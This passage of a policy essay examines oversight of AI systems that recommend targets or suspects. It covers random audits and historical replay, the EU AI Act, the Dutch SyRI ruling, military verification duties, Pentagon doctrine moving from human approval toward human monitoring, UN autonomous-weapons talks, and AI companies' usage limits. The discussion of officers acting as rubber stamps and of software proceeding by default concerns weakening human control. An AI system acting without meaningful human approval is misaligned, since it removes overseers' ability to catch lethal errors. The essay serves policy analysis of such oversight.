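In a report on a forecast that guides patrols, the police might disclose that arrests made on patrol enter the training data. They might also promise a review if one district's share of patrols rises by 10 percentage points while its share of calls from victims stays the same. Regulators and outside groups could then check whether the police kept that promise.

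Gilbert and colleagues propose such reports but give no evidence that they reduce harm. A report can describe only the feedback that its authors know about, so it would be more useful alongside a hold-out group or a noise test. It also does little to stop a forecaster from steering decisions towards predictable targets, a problem that joint scoring rules address more directly. Armies would probably keep most of their reports secret but could show them to an independent inspector.

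### When random tests are unacceptable

Random fraud inquiries are tolerable because an honest claimant usually loses only some time. Police cannot arrest people at random to find out how many criminals their scores miss, and an army cannot bomb random buildings to find out which ones held weapons. Withholding action can be unacceptable too, since police who expect an attack cannot leave a random half of the suspects alone. So the best tests are unavailable for the decisions where a mistake does the most harm.

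Agencies can choose at random which cases to check. Before any strike, an army could randomly pick 100 of 1,000 recommended targets and investigate them thoroughly, using intelligence the system did not have. If 10 turned out to be civilian, it could estimate that 10% of the whole list was wrong, with a 95% range of about 5% to 18%. It should repeat the check whenever it changes the cut-off for recommending a target. The check would not reveal real targets the system had missed unless the army also investigated some sites the system had rejected. The estimate would be too low if analysts failed to recognise some civilian sites.

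Developers often test a new model by historical replay, running it on old cases and comparing its output with what happened. This works badly if the old score decided who received an intervention. Statisticians can correct for that by reweighting old records, but Chen, Sjoding and Wiens point out that the method needs some randomness in who received the intervention. If a hospital treated everyone who scored above 70, it has no records of untreated patients above 70 to reweight. Replay is better suited to narrower questions, such as whether a disqualification check would have flagged the school in Minab.

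Simulation can test a dangerous policy without hurting anyone, but its results depend on what the researchers build into it. The Baltimore study, for example, could not reveal crimes missing from police records.

Independent reviews after attacks draw on real events, but it is hard to tell from those events what the software contributed. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven had reduced civilian harm in Somalia or made targeting more accurate there. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Airwars recorded 64 alleged American strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven's introduction in December 2017, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after.

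Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. Even that increase may have had little to do with Maven, because President Trump had recently designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened the standard for strikes there. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. If it did so routinely, reviewers could compare strikes with and without AI in the same area and under the same rules, although they would also have to check whether commanders had used AI for the harder targets.

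## Laws, doctrine and institutions that limit machine-recommended targeting

Many rules on automated decisions apply only when no person is involved. In most of the systems described so far, a police officer, caseworker or commander formally makes the decision, so these rules would not cover them. Other laws regulate the forecast or what an official does with it, so they can limit a system that only makes recommendations.

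### The European ban on predicting crime from profiles

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has prohibited AI systems that use only profiling or personality assessment to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Profiling means using software to evaluate someone from personal data, such as their address, debts or family. Because the ban applies to the prediction itself, a police force cannot avoid it by having an officer approve each arrest.

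An exception covers software that helps a person assess whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. Detectives who have a witness and a weapon may therefore use software to help analyse the evidence, but not to search for future burglars by age and postcode.

The word "solely" could let police add one more fact to a profile and argue that the ban no longer applies. Under the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines, any additional facts must be real, substantial and meaningful. The guidelines are not binding, so courts will have to decide how much is enough.

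The guidelines also exclude forecasts about places from the ban in principle, so police could usually still use a map like PredPol's. The ban might apply if police then raised a person's score because they lived in a flagged area.

The ban also doesn't cover forecasts of who will become a victim, so Chicago's first list would probably have been allowed, even though officers treated the people on it as possible suspects. The later versions would have been harder to defend because they also covered likely offenders and depended mostly on age.

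### Duties for high-risk systems

The Act classifies many of the remaining tools as high-risk, including police forecasts of who will become a victim, forecasts of reoffending that use more than profiling, and systems that help decide who gets public benefits. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias and override the output. Agencies must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

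These duties clearly cover systems that only recommend, but they do not require an agency to show that its overseers catch mistakes, which was Ben Green's main complaint about such policies. The Act's strictest oversight rule, which requires two people to verify a result separately, applies to identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features, but not to risk scores.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The ban on predicting crime from profiles is already in force.

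The EU AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army could therefore score people in a way that would be illegal for the police. If the army's software were later used for policing, the Act would apply to that use.

### A Dutch court and a Californian city

In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled against System Risk Indication (SyRI), which combined up to 17 categories of government data to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. SyRI only recommended people to agencies for investigation, and a flag did not stop anyone's benefits.

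The court held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. It accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that a flag could significantly affect someone's private life. The government had not disclosed how the model worked, so neither the court nor the people flagged could check it. The government did not appeal.

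The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach to credit scores in 2023. European data-protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. Like the counterfactual test, this approach depends on how much the output influences the result rather than on who formally decides. Police data come under a separate EU directive with a similar restriction, so the ruling does not automatically extend to police scores.

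Santa Cruz, California, was an early user of PredPol's software, and in June 2020 it became the first American city to ban predictive policing. Its ordinance covers forecasts about places as well as people, so it prohibits the crime maps that the European ban mostly allows. The city council can still approve a tool if it is supported by peer-reviewed research, will protect civil rights and will not perpetuate bias. The ordinance binds only the city's own departments, so the county sheriff and federal agencies such as ICE can continue to use forecasts there.

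### The duty to verify military targets

The law of armed conflict applies to an attack whatever software an army used to plan it. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. If they doubt whether a person is a civilian, they must treat the person as one. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but most lawyers regard the duty to take feasible precautions as customary law, which binds every state.

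An officer who approves a name after 20 seconds may be breaking this rule if the army could have allowed more time. But what is feasible depends partly on how fast the army chooses to attack. If commanders schedule 1,000 strikes for one day, a junior officer may have no time to check each target. The duty should therefore also apply to the choice of schedule, because otherwise commanders could avoid it by setting a faster pace.

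Lyngaas reports that the law makes commanders responsible for targeting decisions but sets no explicit limits on using AI to plan or carry out a strike. Gary Corn, a former Pentagon lawyer, told Lyngaas that investigators of a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and any AI output. To answer that, they need records of what the commander saw, which the attacking army usually keeps secret.

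### The Red Cross position

In its *Frequently asked questions*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, lists three military uses of AI that particularly concern it: decision-support systems, autonomous weapons and cyber operations. It does not oppose decision support as such. In its 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, it accepts that software can help armies avoid harming civilians, for example by tracking where civilians are or recognising protective emblems.

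The submission's main condition is that a person must decide whether each attack is lawful, using all the information reasonably available. Someone who attacks based only on a system's output would be a "human rubber stamp". The ICRC warns that an error in one system can spread when several systems contribute to the same decision. A model's training data can also quickly go out of date once a war begins, because each side changes its behaviour to surprise the other.

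The ICRC wants armies to legally review decision-support software that affects how they use weapons, as they already must for new weapons. This would include systems like Lavender and Maven. A single review before deployment could miss later changes, so an army would need to repeat it whenever it retrained the model or changed the cut-off. Officers said the cut-off changed in Gaza.

In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Guyot and Moyes (2026), of the campaign group Article 36, call on states to stop using AI to recommend targets until there are international rules. They want those rules to prevent AI from being the "primary basis" for decisions about life and death. That standard would apply to recommendations, but it would be hard to enforce because an army could claim that the officer's judgement was the primary basis. Records of what officers had checked could test that claim, as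 could exercises that gave officers different lists of recommended targets.

### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and rewrote in 2023. The first version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defined an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets after someone switches it on, "without further intervention by a human operator". The current version requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate".

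Whether the directive covers recommendations depends on where the software runs. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if it finds possible targets, ranks them and points them out to an operator, who chooses which to attack. Software that does this inside a missile launcher is part of a weapon, so the directive covers it. Maven can do similar work on an office computer, but it is not itself a weapon, so the directive does not appear to apply.

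This is a weakness because a recommendation can affect a strike just as much whether the software runs in an office or on a launcher. *Defining Autonomy*, from the American think tank CSIS, argues that the software linking sensors to weapons should count as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, proposes updating the existing definitions. Counting the software as a weapon system would bring Maven under the directive's testing rules. But it might also cover ordinary mapping and messaging software unless the new definition were limited to software that nominates or ranks targets.

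The Pentagon's 2020 guidelines on AI are not limited to weapons, so they cover decision support. They call for appropriate levels of judgement but leave "appropriate" open to interpretation.

### From approving to monitoring

In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how American forces choose targets, without announcing the change. Bloomberg obtained the document, and The Straits Times carried Bloomberg's report under the title *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. The document says that a person currently initiates actions, and it anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future wars and rivals' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

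If officers monitor strikes instead of approving them, the strikes they have no time to review go ahead. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 strikes in a day and officers can review 200. At most 200 go ahead if every strike needs approval, but 800 happen without review if strikes go ahead unless someone stops them.

The passages Bloomberg quoted do not define "action". Letting AI redirect a drone's camera would be a much smaller change than letting it order an attack. The doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and states that commanders remain responsible. It also calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

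A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The Joint Staff said the revision took several years and drew on exercises and wargames, so it may not be a response to the Iran war. In June, the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents that would scan intelligence continuously and offer commanders options. It said the agents would not select or strike targets on their own, but under the counterfactual test they would count as selecting targets if commanders accepted most of their options.

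### The order to rewrite the policy

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, telling the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required yearly reviews after that. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the memorandum also reversed several oversight requirements from the Biden administration.

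Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the hurry in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the revision sped up deployment, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Annual reviews could help if they led the Pentagon to tighten the rules after a mistake, but they could also make it easier to loosen the rules a little each year.

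The 90 days ended on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive. On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for a new autonomous warfare command, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. He wants a path to the command in place by October 2027. On 1 October, the Army ordered faster work on several autonomous systems, including some that fire weapons and some that find targets, for use by the 2028 fiscal year. These plans concern budgets, purchasing and organisation, and as described they add no check on recommended targets.

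### British plans

Britain's 2024 policy on military AI, JSP 936, is broader than the American directive. It covers the military's use of AI in general, so it applies to decision support as well as weapons. The government's 2025 defence review promised a £1 billion "digital targeting web" by 2027, which would link sensors, commanders and weapons to make targeting faster.

In *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) raises concerns about human control under Britain's plans and criticises the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, the ministry would struggle to tell whether faster targeting was killing more civilians, even if it had good rules on AI.

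### What the UN talks cover

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries. An expert group spent three years drafting possible rules. Its December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks.

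Software that recommends a target to someone who then orders the attack does not meet this description of an autonomous weapon. ICRC guidance likewise says that a decision-support system is not an autonomous weapon where a human makes the decision. The description might cover a recommendation system connected directly to a weapon, if an attack could begin without anyone's approval. It therefore matters legally whether a person must approve an attack or only monitors the system. An army could probably stay outside the rules by having someone approve each attack, even if that person never rejected a target.

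Some of the draft's requirements would be useful for decision support too, but they apply only to autonomous weapons. States would have to test these systems in realistic conditions, take steps against automation bias and make sure a human assesses the legal effects of how the systems identify and select targets.

The experts made further changes before adopting their final report on 4 September 2026. In ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written shortly before, the ICRC called the draft a strong basis for negotiations but wanted two more rules:

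- a ban on autonomous weapons that target people
- a limit on other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, leaving out civilian objects that an enemy is using for military purposes

The ICRC's example of the second problem is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while, then returns to civilian use. A weapon that identified it as a military vehicle might attack it after the soldiers had left. A similar limit on recommendations would have ruled out many of the homes bombed in Gaza. It might not have protected the school in Minab, because American records still showed the building as part of a naval base.

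The Straits Times' *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’* reports that 163 countries at the UN General Assembly voted in October for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and nine countries, including China, abstained. But decisions in Geneva under the weapons convention require consensus, so any member could block one.

On 21 November, countries at UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed to "elaborate" a possible agreement by 2028, but did not commit to making it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They can now start drafting rules on autonomous weapons, but the decision, as reported, does not cover software that only recommends targets. The General Assembly has separately asked countries for their views on military AI more broadly, including decision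 support, but that process has not produced binding rules.

### Inspectors and legislators

Outside reviewers can examine a recommended target even when no rule on autonomous weapons applies to it. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general reviewed the department's efforts to reduce civilian harm, which include staff who can check a site whether a person or a program proposed it. But the inspector general can only recommend changes, and American law allows the defence secretary to stop an inquiry that needs sensitive operational plans or intelligence, though Congress must be told.

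Congress has more power than an inspector because it can pass laws and withhold money, but most of its known work on this subject has been letters and hearings. In response, Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions", according to Lyngaas. DefenseScoop found that the Pentagon had disclosed little about how it applies Directive 3000.09 or which weapons it has reviewed.

The House bill would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with another source. It is the most direct proposal because it regulates the recommendation itself. The Senate's draft defence bill for 2027 would authorise a command for robotic and autonomous systems. That provision concerns how the military organises such weapons more than how officers check targets.

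### Limits set by AI companies

A company can also restrict what the military does with its software. Anthropic, whose model Claude works within Maven, prohibited the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the most advanced AI was not reliable enough for such weapons. In early 2026, the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to change its terms, and the company refused. The government then designated the company a "supply chain risk" (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*).

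American forces still used Claude in the Iran war. This was consistent with Anthropic's limits, which did not rule out helping people choose targets. The company's dispute with the Pentagon was about weapons that act alone, so even if Anthropic had won completely, it would not have changed Claude's reported role in ranking targets.

Hours after the government's decision, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. The contract wording that Varella quotes bars the military from using OpenAI's system to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This limit depends partly on a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite. If a new version of Directive 3000.09 required less human control, the contract might allow more even if its wording stayed the same.

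By May, the government had barred Anthropic from military work and replaced it with OpenAI and other companies, Klare reports. An appeals court later upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline on C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). The June memorandum also discourages other suppliers from resisting. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that contracts must stop suppliers from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" against the memorandum's policy.

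The government is reasonably concerned that an unelected supplier able to switch off a system during a war would have great power over military operations. But a developer may know better than its customer where a model fails. An agreement could let the company refuse a use before deployment and require it to report failures, while preventing it from suddenly withdrawing the system during an operation. Varella also cites a group of academics who argue that companies should not be the last check on unreasonable government demands.

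### Whether a binding rule is needed

Supporters of a binding rule think that without one, countries will interpret human control however suits them. Austria made this argument at a September meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, warning against a "myriad of national approaches". For example, according to Varella, the United States rejected the term "human control" at the March talks and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". An officer who sincerely trusted a faulty list might satisfy the American wording without any real control over which targets were on it.

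Russia told the September meeting that existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI, and that it had heard no convincing case for new restrictions. It wants each country to decide how to exercise human control, and argues that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. According to a separate United Nations transcript, Turkey accepted the experts' report but declared that the report's wording on control and judgement creates no new legal standard.

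The existing legal duty to verify targets already applies when a system only recommends them, while a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not. This is a reason to rely on existing law for such systems. But the duty depends on what was feasible, and the army that carried out the attack usually holds the evidence. A more specific rule could require armies to record each recommendation and check it against an independent source. Reviewers could then establish whether an officer had followed the rule without judging how carefully the officer had thought.

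Others worry mainly that a rival will act faster. Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to American special forces, argues that AI is exponentially increasing the speed at which commanders must make decisions. If enemy missiles will arrive in 30 seconds, waiting for an officer to approve each interception could cost lives. The argument for skipping approval is much weaker for a building that planners listed weeks ago, since taking an hour to check it would rarely help the enemy. The ICRC also warns that faster operations raise the risk of miscalculation and escalation, so speed can endanger the side that acts faster.

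A treaty on human control would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but officers might approve every strike in one command centre while software proceeds by default in an identical one. Switching between these arrangements might take only a new setting. A government that suspected its rival of letting software proceed by default would have a reason to do the same. National rules on checking recommended targets depend less on trusting a rival, because a country's own courts and legislators can demand the records. Such rules would also cause little delay in striking buildings and other fixed sites if planners checked those sites before the war.
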